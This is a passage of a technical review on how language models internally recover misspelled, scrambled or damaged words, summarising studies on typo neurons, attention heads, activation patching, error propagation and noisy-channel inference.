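This is fairly good evidence that the model uses early word representations, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers found words with the input matrix but removed them with vectors from the output matrix. Gemma uses the same vectors for both, but Qwen2.5-7B has separate ones, so the removed direction may not be the one they decoded. Second, they do not report removing an unrelated direction of similar size, which would show how much damage comes from any disturbance to the early layers.

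In a different experiment, Yang and colleagues tested how the model builds the word by blocking attention between letters of the same word, while leaving attention between different words intact. Blocking it from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, and blocking it only from deeper layers had a much smaller effect. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models. The model therefore has to combine information from a word's letters early to form the word.

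In one example, a model was given "What is the capital of France?" spelled out letter by letter, and it gave "Paris" a probability of more than 0.999. When the researchers blocked attention only among the six letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18, just ahead of "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model's likeliest answers were still cities, and usually capitals, but it no longer clearly favored the capital of France. Later positions could still attend to each of the six letters separately, but this did not make up for the missing word.

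### Why the recovery score does not predict robustness

Llama-3.2-3B has a higher recovery score than Qwen2.5-7B but loses far more accuracy, partly because of when it recovers the words. Only about a quarter of the words were decodable in Llama's early layers, but removing those did great damage, while most words were decodable in its later layers, where removing them had little effect. Llama's score of 69.9% therefore comes mostly from words that became decodable too late to be useful. A monitor at the layer with the highest score could read the words well after the model had used them.

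Within a family of similar models, early recovery is a better guide to robustness. Yang and colleagues found that larger models recovered more words early and lost less accuracy. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 points with 3 billion, and 2.3 points with 7 billion. Gemma-2 lost 33.7 points with 2 billion parameters and 3.5 points with 9 billion. But larger models are also better at many other things, so early recovery may not be the only cause of their robustness.

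Even the early curve can mislead when comparing models from different families. Mistral-7B recovered words in roughly the same way as Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy fell 58.4 points to 25%, about chance on four-option questions. Neither of the two design differences tested, sharing input and output vectors and limiting how far attention can reach, explained the gap. A recovery score can therefore help locate where word formation happens within a model, but it poorly predicts which of two unrelated models will handle damaged text better.

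### The same text in different tokens

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) asked how a model learns to treat different segmentations of the same text alike when training normally shows it only the standard one. They call full equivalence between segmentations "segmentation symmetry".

They followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model, through its training. At successive points, they gave it programming problems with the standard segmentation and with several unusual ones. They then compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

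x = h(unusual) − h(standard)

They measured the length of the average displacement x, which is large if unusual segmentations all push the state in the same direction, and how much the displacements varied across segmentations, which is large if the directions differ.

Both measures shrank considerably during training but did not reach zero. The model had learned to treat the segmentations as nearly equivalent, though nobody had trained it to. Typos showed a similar pattern. The average displacement settled in every layer but the last, where it grew for both kinds of change. The last measurement differs from the one before it only by the final normalisation step, so the growth may be partly due to scale and does not necessarily mean that the model undid its earlier work.

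The remaining differences affected what the model wrote. Jain and colleagues gave instruction-trained OLMo-2-7B several differently segmented copies of each programming problem. The model failed more often on these copies than with standard tokens, but it also solved a few problems it had never solved with standard tokens.

Jain and colleagues then compared the effects of unusual segmentation and typos, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts worked. With typos, the model solved more problems and almost always failed on fewer, even though only typos damage the text. However, the two changes were not equally severe, because the resegmented prompts contained more tokens. Jain and colleagues also suggest that typos produce more varied attempts, which makes it more likely that one succeeds. The comparison at least shows that text can keep all its information and still be difficult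 for a model to process.

### Finding the correct spelling of a misspelled word

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the correct word also appears when the input misspells it. The test used 50 sentences that each ended in a common misspelling, such as one of "language". The researchers looked for the correct word in the hidden state at the misspelled word's last token. A method succeeded at a given layer if it ranked the correct word among its top ten tokens.

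They compared several ways of reading the hidden state. One ranks tokens by how closely their input vectors align with that state, much as Yang and colleagues did. Another, the logit lens, uses the output matrix. Their own method, iLens, sends the hidden state through the model's remaining layers but blocks attention to all other positions, and reads the result from the output vocabulary. Any word recovered this way must come from information the state already contained, because the rest of the sentence can add nothing.

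The table shows the success rates averaged over layers. A word that a method can read in a quarter of the layers contributes 25%.

| Model | Input vectors | Logit lens | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B | 89.2% | 11.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7% | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4% | 16.7% | 28.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.1% | 11.2% | 20.8% |

In OLMo3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, the correct spelling was easy to find with the input vectors and first appeared about a tenth of the way through the layers. By that point, these models evidently represent many misspelled words in nearly the same way as the correctly spelled ones.

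In Gemma3-12B, the same method, which uses only the input vectors, found almost nothing, but iLens found the correct word on average about a fifth of the way through the model. That average counts a word that never appears as 100%, so at most about a fifth of the words can have been missing throughout. A low recovery score may therefore mean only that the method does not suit the model. Qwen2.5-7B's low score in the experiments with separate letters may have a similar explanation.

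Finding a word with iLens shows that the state at that layer contains enough information to recover the word without further information from the rest of the sentence. It does not prove that the model had already recovered the word by then, because iLens runs the remaining feed-forward parts of the network, which could themselves correct the misspelling. The misspellings tested were also common ones, which a model has probably seen many times during training and may have learned as alternative spellings. That would make them easier to recover than random typos.

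### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that repair typos. They needed a task in which a typo would matter and the answer would be a single word, so they asked models to name the word that fits a dictionary definition. Given "a young swan", the model should answer "cygnet".

For each family of models, they chose 1,000 or 5,000 definitions that the models could answer correctly, so accuracy on clean text was 100%. They then found the words in each definition that most affected the answer and inserted a random letter or digit into them. With two typos, "a young swan" becomes "a youneg s5wan". One typo reduced accuracy to 69% in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the ten models they tested, and to 96% in Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest.

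The researchers next compared how strongly individual neurons responded. A neuron here is one of the many intermediate values that the feed-forward part of a layer calculates. To exclude neurons that merely respond to an extra token, they included the correctly spelled text split into as many tokens as the misspelled version. Each neuron's score was

Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split))

where s is its average activation at the affected words and just before the answer. Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on misspelled text, 0.2 on clean text and 0.7 on clean text with extra tokens. Compared with clean text alone, it seems to respond strongly to typos, by 0.7. Its score is only 0.2, because most of the response comes from the extra token.

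The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. All the models had many of them in the middle layers. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also had many in the last fifth of their layers, while the larger Gemma 2 models had most in the first fifth. When each definition contained sixteen typos, Gemma's late layers also had more typo neurons.

Tsuji and colleagues conclude that early and late layers fix typos using nearby text, and that middle layers do the main repair using the wider context. The locations they found are informative, but the proposed roles remain a hypothesis. The team based these roles on the stages that Lad and others described, and did not measure how much context each group of neurons uses. They also did not disable the early, middle and late groups separately to test whether one group can work without another.

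### What happens without those neurons

If typo neurons repair typos, disabling them should lower accuracy on misspelled text and leave accuracy on clean text largely unchanged. The researchers set them to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table gives the results for four models, with one typo in each definition.

| Model | Typo text, nothing disabled | Typo text, random neurons disabled | Typo text, typo neurons disabled | Clean text, random neurons disabled | Clean text, typo neurons disabled |
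|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

In Gemma 2 2B, disabling the typo neurons cut accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on misspelled text and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean text. For both kinds of text, accuracy was 14 points lower than after disabling random neurons. These neurons matter for understanding the definition, but they are not specific to typos. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they help with grammar and word structure in general.

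The Qwen 2.5 results give a little more support for a specialised role. In the 3B model, disabling typo neurons lowered the score on misspelled text by 20 points more than disabling random neurons did, and the score on clean text by 15 points more. In the 32B model, the differences were 11 and 6 points. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so a five-point gap between misspelled and clean text is weak evidence.

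A neuron can also respond to a typo because the typo has disrupted it. Tsuji and colleagues compared definitions that Gemma 2 models still answered correctly despite a typo with ones where the typo led to a wrong answer. In the 9B and 27B models, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the model failed, and more were between about a fifth and two fifths of the way through the layers when it succeeded. This makes the slightly deeper neurons better candidates for repair and suggests that some of the early activity is a symptom of damage. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish repair from damage in any particular neuron with this method.

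### Attention heads

Each neuron works at a single token position, so any repair that combines fragments or uses context also needs attention heads. Tsuji and colleagues measured how evenly each head spread its attention over the preceding tokens, again comparing misspelled text with clean text and with the extra-token version. The heads that changed most spread their attention more widely in misspelled text. Changes towards a narrower focus were about a tenth as large. This would fit heads gathering information from the whole definition, but a head might also spread its attention because it no longer detected the word it usually attends to.

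Examples from individual heads were mixed. When "not refined or processed" became "not refined or pbrocessed", one head about an eighth of the way through Gemma 2 9B responded to links in meaning between words, which could help identify the damaged word. Another high-scoring head mainly marked sentence boundaries, and the researchers judged that the typo had disrupted it.

Disabling attention heads did not settle which ones carry out repair. In Gemma 2 27B, disabling the typo heads lowered accuracy on misspelled text to 0.67, but disabling an equal number of random heads lowered it further, to 0.33. Qwen 2.5 3B showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling to 0.41 without the typo heads and to 0.88 without random ones. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, so a single random draw can easily include a head that the whole model depends on.

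In an informal case study, Llama-3.2-1B described a computer when asked for the meaning of "comptuer". After the experimenter disabled one attention head in the first layer, the model answered that the word meant "to be a part of something". Disabling the head had no noticeable effect on text without typos. The head moves information between tokens that belong to the same word, so it also helps process rare words that are spelled correctly.

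In a further test without helpful context, the experimenter disabled each head in turn, and only this one had a large effect on whether the model gave the correct spelling. All the misspelled words in that test had their first two letters swapped, so typos that add or remove letters may depend on other heads. The test could also have missed important heads if backup heads took over when those were disabled.

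Decoding the head's output mostly gave tokens that began with the last letter of the previous fragment. It rarely gave the word's earlier fragments, which the experimenter had expected the head to copy to the word's last token. The head therefore seems to pass on spelling clues, and the model has to form the word from them elsewhere.

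## How does the effect of an error travel through the model?

A typo damages one or a few token positions, but the model computes its answer at the last position. Attention has to carry any effect of the typo there, and it can only carry information to later positions.

### Clues before and after the error

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the attention output at token i and layer l as

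a(i, l) = attn(h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1), …, h(i, l−1))

Each layer computes the hidden state at position i from the previous layer's hidden states at positions 1 to i. The same limit applies at every layer down to the tokens, so a hidden state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i, however deep the layer. Extra layers let the model do more with those tokens, but they never bring in later ones.

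The earlier example "hoise" could mean "house" or "noise". In "We painted the walls of the hoise", the clues "painted" and "walls" come before the error. Attention can bring information from them to the error's position, so the model could interpret the word as "house" there, and every later position could use the result.

In "The hoise kept me awake" and "The hoise has four bedrooms", the words that show what "hoise" means come after it. Both sentences begin with the same two words, so the hidden states at "hoise" are identical at every layer and cannot represent "noise" in one sentence and "house" in the other. At best, they keep both candidates open until the model reaches "awake" or "bedrooms". A monitor that reads at the error site would find the word unresolved at any layer.

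The same happens with correctly spelled words. *ICA Lens* (2026), which splits hidden states into interpretable components, uses a text that first describes a bank with vaults and then a bank of earth beside a river. At the second "bank", components for finance and investment were active, because the words about earth and the river come after it.

Giving the model the text twice is one way around the limit. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) compared sentences with the same first half and different endings. The hidden states for the first half are normally identical, but when each sentence was repeated, those in the second copy reflected its ending. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) repeated the prompt for seven commercial models and found significantly better answers in 47 of 70 tests and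 significantly worse answers in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. Neither study tested typos, but a model given a repeated prompt could use "bedrooms" in the first copy when it processes the second "hoise".

The masked diffusion models in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) do not have this limit. They attend in both directions, so a model's representation of a damaged word can draw on context from either side.

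### The first reading stays in memory

When a later word settles the meaning of a sentence, the earlier hidden states do not change, and later positions can still read them. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether later positions do read them, using sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A model processes "the deer" before it reaches "ran", the word that shows the deer is not what the man hunted.

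Ding then gave the models the start of another sentence, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". The discarded reading of the misleading sentence still influenced the models, which leaned towards treating "the baby" as the object of "washed". Averaged over 22 models, the effect was 76% as large as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object of "hunted".

To find where this influence came from, Ding replaced the hidden states of "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence in which a comma after "hunted" rules out the wrong reading. Across nine models, this left 37% of the effect on average, and almost none in the two largest, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. The influence therefore came from states computed before the correction, although newer ones were available.

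An error can also affect the answer after an explicit correction. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models still leaned towards Thursday more than they did after a control text that mentioned Thursday for a different event. In six models, this effect reached the answer through positions after the first statement, including the correction itself.

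*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studied two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. When answering follow-up questions about misleading sentences, the models neither repaired the grammatical features they had formed while reading nor built new ones.

None of these sentences contains a typo, and a misspelled word may leave a weaker first reading than a grammatical phrase does. But the examples show that a model can incorporate a correction while the mistaken reading remains at the position where it began. A monitor that averages over all positions would include both the old reading and the new one.

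### Tracing an error with patches

Garg and Beck followed the effects of actual damage, first in two small transformers they built, which had 4 and 10 layers and used attention but no feed-forward parts. They trained both only on undamaged number sequences in which the step grows by one each time, such as 46, 47, 49, 52, 56.

The tests replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong numbers, always leaving the last one intact. When 10% of the numbers were replaced with zeros, the 10-layer model still predicted the next number correctly 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 67% with 30% replaced and 23% with 50% replaced. Its training included no damaged sequences, so some tolerance for errors came from learning the task itself.

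They also tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks were science questions, common-sense questions, and factual questions whose answers were in an accompanying passage. Besides shuffling letters, deleting words and replacing words, they inserted irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim." Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, and irrelevant sentences did the least.

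To trace the damage, they used activation patching, copying clean hidden states into the corrupted run. At each layer they patched all the damaged positions together, then separately all the undamaged ones, and measured the change in the model's raw score for the correct token each time. They divided the absolute change by the number of positions patched to get the average effect per damaged position and per undamaged position.

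Patching requires the two prompts to line up token by token, so in the pretrained models Garg and Beck patched only replaced words and shuffled letters, and left out prompts whose token count had changed. The results do not cover typos that break a word into more tokens.

In the first layer (layer 0) of the 10-layer model, a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of an undamaged one. By layers 3 to 4, undamaged positions had the larger effect, and damaged ones had almost none. In the late layers, nearly all the effect was at the prediction position, the last token of the prompt. The pretrained models showed the same two phases in all three tasks, though the depth of the crossover varied by task.

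Garg and Beck also separated what each layer's attention added from what the residual stream already held. At undamaged positions in the 10-layer model, each layer added a similar amount, and the accumulated effect grew steadily from layer 0 to layer 4.

### How much of this pattern is inevitable?

Whenever the damage affects the answer, the architecture means that the effect must start at the damaged positions and end at an undamaged one, even if the model repairs nothing. Before the first layer, an undamaged position holds the same vector in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final position alone, which Garg and Beck never damage, so patching any other position changes nothing.

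Meng and colleagues called the strong late effect at the last token "unsurprising". *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses full recovery from a last-layer patch only to check that the method works, and bases its conclusions on the preceding layer.

The architecture doesn't determine when the transfer happens or which route it takes. In the 10-layer model, the damaged positions had lost their influence before the halfway point. The crossover remained when Garg and Beck excluded the prediction position, so the route also ran partly through other undamaged positions. The prediction position had 17 times the effect of the other undamaged positions, but there were often dozens of those, so their combined effect could still have been large.

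But this kind of transfer also happens when the answer needs information from an earlier token and there is no damaged word to restore. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) describes patching experiments on reasoning models in which changing one token in the reasoning reversed the answer. The effect of patching that token faded in later layers, just as the effect at the answer tokens began to appear.

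A growing patching effect at undamaged positions is a sign that the error's influence has spread to them and the model has not repaired the damage. Patching changes the output only if the corrupted run still differs from the clean run in a way that matters. Suppose a model turned "Crance" fully into "France" at the error site before any other position had read it. Patching the error site after that would do nothing, and neither would patching later positions, because all of them would already match the clean run.

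Some of that growth may come from the patching method. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a model that has to match names to descriptions using marker tokens. Restoring the clean marker states before layer 13 had no effect, because layers 13 to 16 wrote information from the corrupted names into the markers again. An early patch at an undamaged position can fail for the same reason, even if the state there already matters. Later patches have a larger effect because fewer layers remain to overwrite them.

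The crossover also shows only roughly when the transfer happens. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) points out that patching the residual stream shows the latest layer at which a change still works, but not which attention heads moved the information. A monitor's designer can therefore use the crossover to estimate when the model has finished reading the damaged position, but not to find a layer where the hidden states are clean again.

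### What separates success from failure

Garg and Beck measured the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted hidden states at the prediction position. In the 10-layer model, the similarity stayed near 0.95 across the layers when the model answered correctly, and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it did not. Even when the answer was correct, the corrupted hidden state did not return exactly to the clean one.

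The gap at the last layer is partly expected, because the model computes its prediction directly from that state, and a state close to the clean one will usually produce the same number. The earlier layers are more informative. Similarity to the clean state predicted success with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95 across layers and types of damage, even among sequences with the same amount of damage, so similarity reflected more than how badly a sequence was damaged.

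The separation was weaker in the pretrained models. When Garg and Beck deleted or replaced words in the factual questions, failures drifted away from successes in late layers. When they shuffled letters or added irrelevant sentences, and on the two multiple-choice tasks generally, successes and failures often stayed close together. Classifiers that used the whole hidden state predicted the outcome better than cosine similarity did, so the relevant differences probably lie in particular directions that the overall angle obscures. A small angle is therefore poor evidence that the model has recovered the meaning of text with ordinary typos.

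### Why failures look more nonlinear

Garg and Beck also tested how smoothly the answer changes as the hidden state at the prediction position moves from its clean value towards its corrupted one. If h is the clean state, e is the difference between the corrupted and clean states, and g is the model's raw score for the answer, the error of a straight-line prediction is

r(α) = |g(h + αe) − g(h) − α ∇g · e|

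The gradient ∇g gives the slope of the score at the clean state, and α is the fraction of the way towards the corrupted state. Suppose the slope predicts that the score will fall by 0.25 a quarter of the way there and by 1 at the corrupted state. If the score actually falls by 0.3 and 5 at those points, the errors are 0.05 and 4. The slope predicted the score well near the clean state but greatly underestimated the total fall.

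Failures had larger errors than successes, by a factor that depends on the models and the comparison.

| Models | Comparison | Failures relative to successes |
|---|---|---|
| Small arithmetic models | Error all the way to the corrupted state, up to | 6–8 times |
| Pretrained models | Error a quarter of the way | about 2 times |
| Pretrained models | Error all the way | about 4 times |
| Four pretrained models, each separately | Fitted slope for the growth of the error | 3.4–8.9 times |

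Garg and Beck also mention a factor of about 8 beside a plot of pretrained models, without saying which model it refers to. The direction of the result is consistent, but its size is less certain.

They argue that the rise from 2 to 4 shows that failures meet more curvature, meaning that the slope itself changes along the way. They reason that a larger displacement alone would give a constant ratio. But simple curvature would give a constant ratio too, because its error is about

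r(α) ≈ ½ α² |eᵀHe|

where H contains the second derivatives of the score. The factor α² is the same for successes and failures, so it cancels when one divides one error by the other. A rising ratio needs something beyond simple curvature, such as a sudden change after a threshold. With a threshold, a larger displacement could cause the rise by itself, since it would carry more of the failures across.

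*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) also reports such thresholds. It describes regions in which small changes to a hidden state barely affect the output, with sharp boundaries between them. Untrained models did not have these regions, and the boundaries sharpened during training.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes experiments that rotated early hidden states in six models and measured the change in a much deeper layer. Small rotations had little effect. The models were more sensitive to rotations towards a single concept, such as wealth or gender, than to equally large rotations towards a mixture of two concepts. A typo that pushes the state towards another meaningful word might therefore do more harm than an equally large but meaningless disturbance.

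Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that later layers tend to move artificial hidden states towards regions typical of real text, which they call basins. This could help a model recover from a typo that leaves the hidden state in the right basin. If the typo moves the state into another word's basin, the same process could reinforce the wrong reading. These three studies changed hidden states directly and did not test misspelled text, so they offer only a possible explanation for the failures in Garg and Beck's study.

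### Removing attention and training on damage

To test whether particular attention heads were responsible for recovery, Garg and Beck disabled 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer of the 10-layer model. Each disabled head spread its attention evenly over the current and earlier positions, regardless of their content. The table shows accuracy on sequences with zeros, averaged over the choice of layer.

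| Numbers replaced | No heads disabled | 4 heads | 6 heads | All 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.225 |

Recovery from light damage does not depend on a single layer's ability to choose where to attend. The first row's average over ten layers is unlikely to hide one essential layer, because the average could not have exceeded 0.90 if disabling one layer had reduced accuracy to zero.

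The effect of an error must still travel through attention somewhere, since these models cannot move information between positions any other way. The other nine layers were intact in every test and may have carried the effect instead. Disabling heads in several layers at once would test this. A single first-layer head affected misspelled words in Llama-3.2-1B, so the pretrained models may also be less evenly organised.

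Training on damaged sequences made the 10-layer model much more robust. Garg and Beck took a fifth of the original training sequences, replaced some numbers with zeros, and trained the model further to predict the original numbers. The best version was trained with half the numbers replaced. Its accuracy fell to 50% at 90% damage, compared with 40% damage before the extra training, while its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.7%. Heavier damage in training reduced clean accuracy more, to 92.2% with 70% of the numbers replaced and to 60% with 90% replaced.

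The further training also made the model's response closer to linear, even after accounting for the size of the displacement, and the improvement was largest at around 50% damage. Linearity and robustness both improved when the researchers changed the training. This is stronger evidence of a link between them than the comparison between successes and failures, but it does not show that one caused the other.

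Training Llama-3-8B on damaged text also helped, most clearly on factual questions and when words were shuffled, replaced or deleted. The gains on the multiple-choice tasks were smaller, and no single level of damage worked best in every case.

The number sequences are also unusually easy to continue when damaged. In a sequence with a constant step, a model can work out the next number by adding the gap between any two intact neighbours to the last number, which is always intact. It can ignore the zeros without working out what they replaced. A model that tolerates 90% damage may therefore have become better at finding the intact numbers rather than at restoring the missing ones.

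## Do models infer the intended message, or merely tolerate errors?

A model can answer a damaged prompt correctly without working out what the writer meant. It can answer "Who wrote the paly Hamlet?" without identifying "paly", because the rest of the question is enough. Similarly, if a long email mentions an invoice twenty times, once as "invioce", the nineteen correct mentions may make the misspelling's effect negligible. But to answer "What is the capital of Crance?", the model has to infer at least which country the writer meant.

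A monitor that reads repaired text works only if the model inferred the intended word. If the model ignored the damaged word, or the surrounding context outweighed it, the restored word may not be represented at any layer or position. Each of these three explanations can hold for different words in the same prompt.

The three explanations make different predictions. If a model infers the intended text, damage should do less harm when the remaining letters still identify the word, and the model should sometimes restore the wrong word. If the undamaged text is enough on its own, deleting the damaged word should do no harm either. If clean tokens dilute the damage, the harm should depend on how much of the text is damaged, regardless of which letters are wrong, and adding clean text on the same subject should reduce it.

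### Scrambled text

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that separates these explanations fairly well. The researchers gave models 346 multiple-choice questions about recent news, each with a passage containing the answer. They left the questions and options intact but scrambled the letters within words in the passage, as in "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". For comparison, they replaced the letters with random ones, so that a model had little to use except the question, the options and its own knowledge.

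| Passage | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97.7% | 88.4% |
| Scrambled, first and last letters kept | 95.7% | 80.6% |
| All letters scrambled | 93.4% | 67.9% |
| Random letters | 62.1% | 57.2% |

GPT-4 could answer 62% of the questions without a readable passage, so many of its correct answers are not evidence of repair. An intact passage raised its accuracy by 35.6 points, and it kept 31.2 points of that gain (88%) when every word was scrambled. Dilution by clean words cannot explain this, because the passage had almost none left. Llama-2-70B kept only 34% of its gain.

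Lighter damage is less informative. Llama-2-70B lost 2 points when a fifth of the words were scrambled, 8 when half were, and 21 when all were. Any of the three explanations could produce that pattern. Ordinary typos usually affect a small share of the words, so a correct answer to a prompt with a few typos does not show how the model reached it.

Cao and colleagues also asked the models to write out the original sentences. GPT-4 removed 96% of the damage, measured in single-letter edits, but Llama-2-70B's attempts at fully scrambled sentences were further from the originals than the scrambled versions were. On one scrambled maths problem, GPT-4 wrote out the corrected question before solving it, without being asked. Models can therefore do some of the repair in the text they write, and a monitor that reads only the prompt would miss it.

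Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, studied three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They scrambled the inner letters of one word in a passage, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the intact word and that of the scrambled word's last token.

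The similarity rose to nearly 1 by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the context made almost no difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words. Wei and colleagues conclude that models rely on the form of the word, unlike people, who use context when the letters are not enough.

The experiment does not establish that contrast, because the letters alone were probably enough to identify each word. Every test word had at least ten letters, and hardly any English word except "relationship" could become "relatinioshp". When only one candidate fits the letters, its prior makes no difference in the noisy-channel formula, so an ideal Bayesian reader would ignore the context too. Removing the words after the scrambled one also could not have changed its hidden state. A better test would use short misspellings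 with several possible corrections, such as "hoise".

Shuffling the inner letters of a word can produce a different word, as when "form" becomes "from". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that such collisions are fairly rare in a large collection of British English, and that the surrounding words often settle the meaning. BERT, an older model, could use those words to tell the candidates apart. So at least one language model uses context when the spelling is ambiguous, although BERT can use the words that come afterwards as well as those before.

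### Dropped and added words

Scrambled words test whether a model can identify a word. The candle sentences test whether it also treats some errors as more likely than others, as people do when they restore a missing "to" more readily than they remove an extra one. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave these sentences to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They presented each of 20 items 1,000 times and asked questions such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?"

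| Sentence | Plausible reading, ChatGPT | Plausible reading, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| "The mother gave the candle the daughter" | 92% | 54% |
| "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" | 56% | 47% |

ChatGPT showed the human pattern, but Vicuna's difference was not statistically significant. Vicuna also gave non-literal answers to 37% of the plausible sentences, compared with 3% for ChatGPT, so it often simply misunderstood. ChatGPT overrode the wording 54% of the time, compared with 34% for people in the original experiments, though those experiments covered more constructions. ChatGPT's training data may have included descriptions of those experiments, but the pattern remained when Cai and colleagues left out the sentences quoted in the earlier papers.

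A model could produce this difference without representing errors. The word "to" marks who receives something, so a model that only weighs grammatical clues against plausibility would also read the sentence more literally when "to" is present.

A larger comparison covered about 20 models and 1,905 people. Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, scored how closely each model's answers matched the human ones:

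score = 1 − ½ [KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)]

P and Q are the distributions of human and model answers, M is their average, and KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. On the implausible sentences, Llama-3.1-70B scored 80 out of 100, GPT-3.5-turbo 71 and GPT-4o 47. A low score could mean that a model was too literal or not literal enough. With base-2 logarithms, if people split evenly between two answers and a model always gives the same one, it scores about 69 whichever answer it gives. GPT-4o's low score therefore means that its answers differed from people's, but it may have interpreted the sentences better than they did.

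### Inference or skipped grammar?

A model that takes the plausible reading may have reasoned about errors, or it may have given the grammar too little attention, as in the "good-enough" account of human reading. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) made models solve arithmetic while reading by inserting sums between the words of each sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the =". They then asked the models who had done what. As a control, the models read the same mixture but ignored the sums.

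GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini generally lost more accuracy on implausible sentences when they had to do the sums, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100%. Four other models did worse whenever sums were present, whether or not they had to solve them. In a human comparison with 14 usable participants, the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2.5 points without sums to 6.4 points with them.

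Emura and Sugawara call the shift "rational inference", but they say they are describing behaviour and leave its mechanism open. Under load, the three models failed most on sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which gives some idea of the mechanism. Removing "to" makes the sentence sensible, so a reader who allows for errors might reinterpret it. But a reader who skips small words would see "chef send friend gift" and notice nothing odd either.

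Passive sentences distinguish the two explanations better. To make sense of "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", a reader would have to suppose that two words were added by mistake, and people rarely undo changes that large. A reader who skips the small words would again see nothing wrong. GPT-4o often failed on these sentences too, which looks more like skipping grammar than reasoning about errors. The test could not be repeated with a missing "to", because all seven models fell below the required 80% accuracy on that construction even without sums.

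### Adjusting to an error-prone source

A reader with a model of errors should change it to suit the writer. In simplified form, Wu and Cai make both parts of the noisy-channel formula depend on who is communicating:

P(message | text, writer) ∝ P(text | message, writer) × P(message | writer)

Language models take account of who is speaking when they judge what that person is likely to mean. Cai and colleagues gave ChatGPT words whose meaning differs between Britain and America, such as "bonnet", and asked for an associated word. Its answers fit the American meaning 46% of the time when the user claimed to be American and 36% when the user claimed to be British. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models rated incomplete instructions lower when the speaker had been strictly literal. The difference was 0.6 points for a GPT model, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. Neither test involved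 a writer who makes mistakes.

Research on speech recognition comes closer to showing that a model can learn a particular source's errors. *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation to Speakers* (Roll, Graham and colleagues, 2025) gave Phi-4 Multimodal 12 example recordings with transcripts, about 50 seconds in all. The model's word error rate fell by 19.7%, or 1.2 percentage points, and the gain was largest when the examples came from the same speaker as the test recording. The model evidently learned something about how that person's words sound, but a similar test with typing errors might give a different result.

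An experiment by Cao and colleagues bears on whether models learn a source's errors from its earlier text. They showed models four solved examples before a fully scrambled maths question, and the questions in the examples were either clean or scrambled. If models learn this way, the scrambled examples should help more. With scrambled rather than clean examples, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 30% to 35%, but GPT-4's fell from 64% to 60%. This is weak evidence against such learning, because a fully scrambled question already makes the kind of damage obvious.

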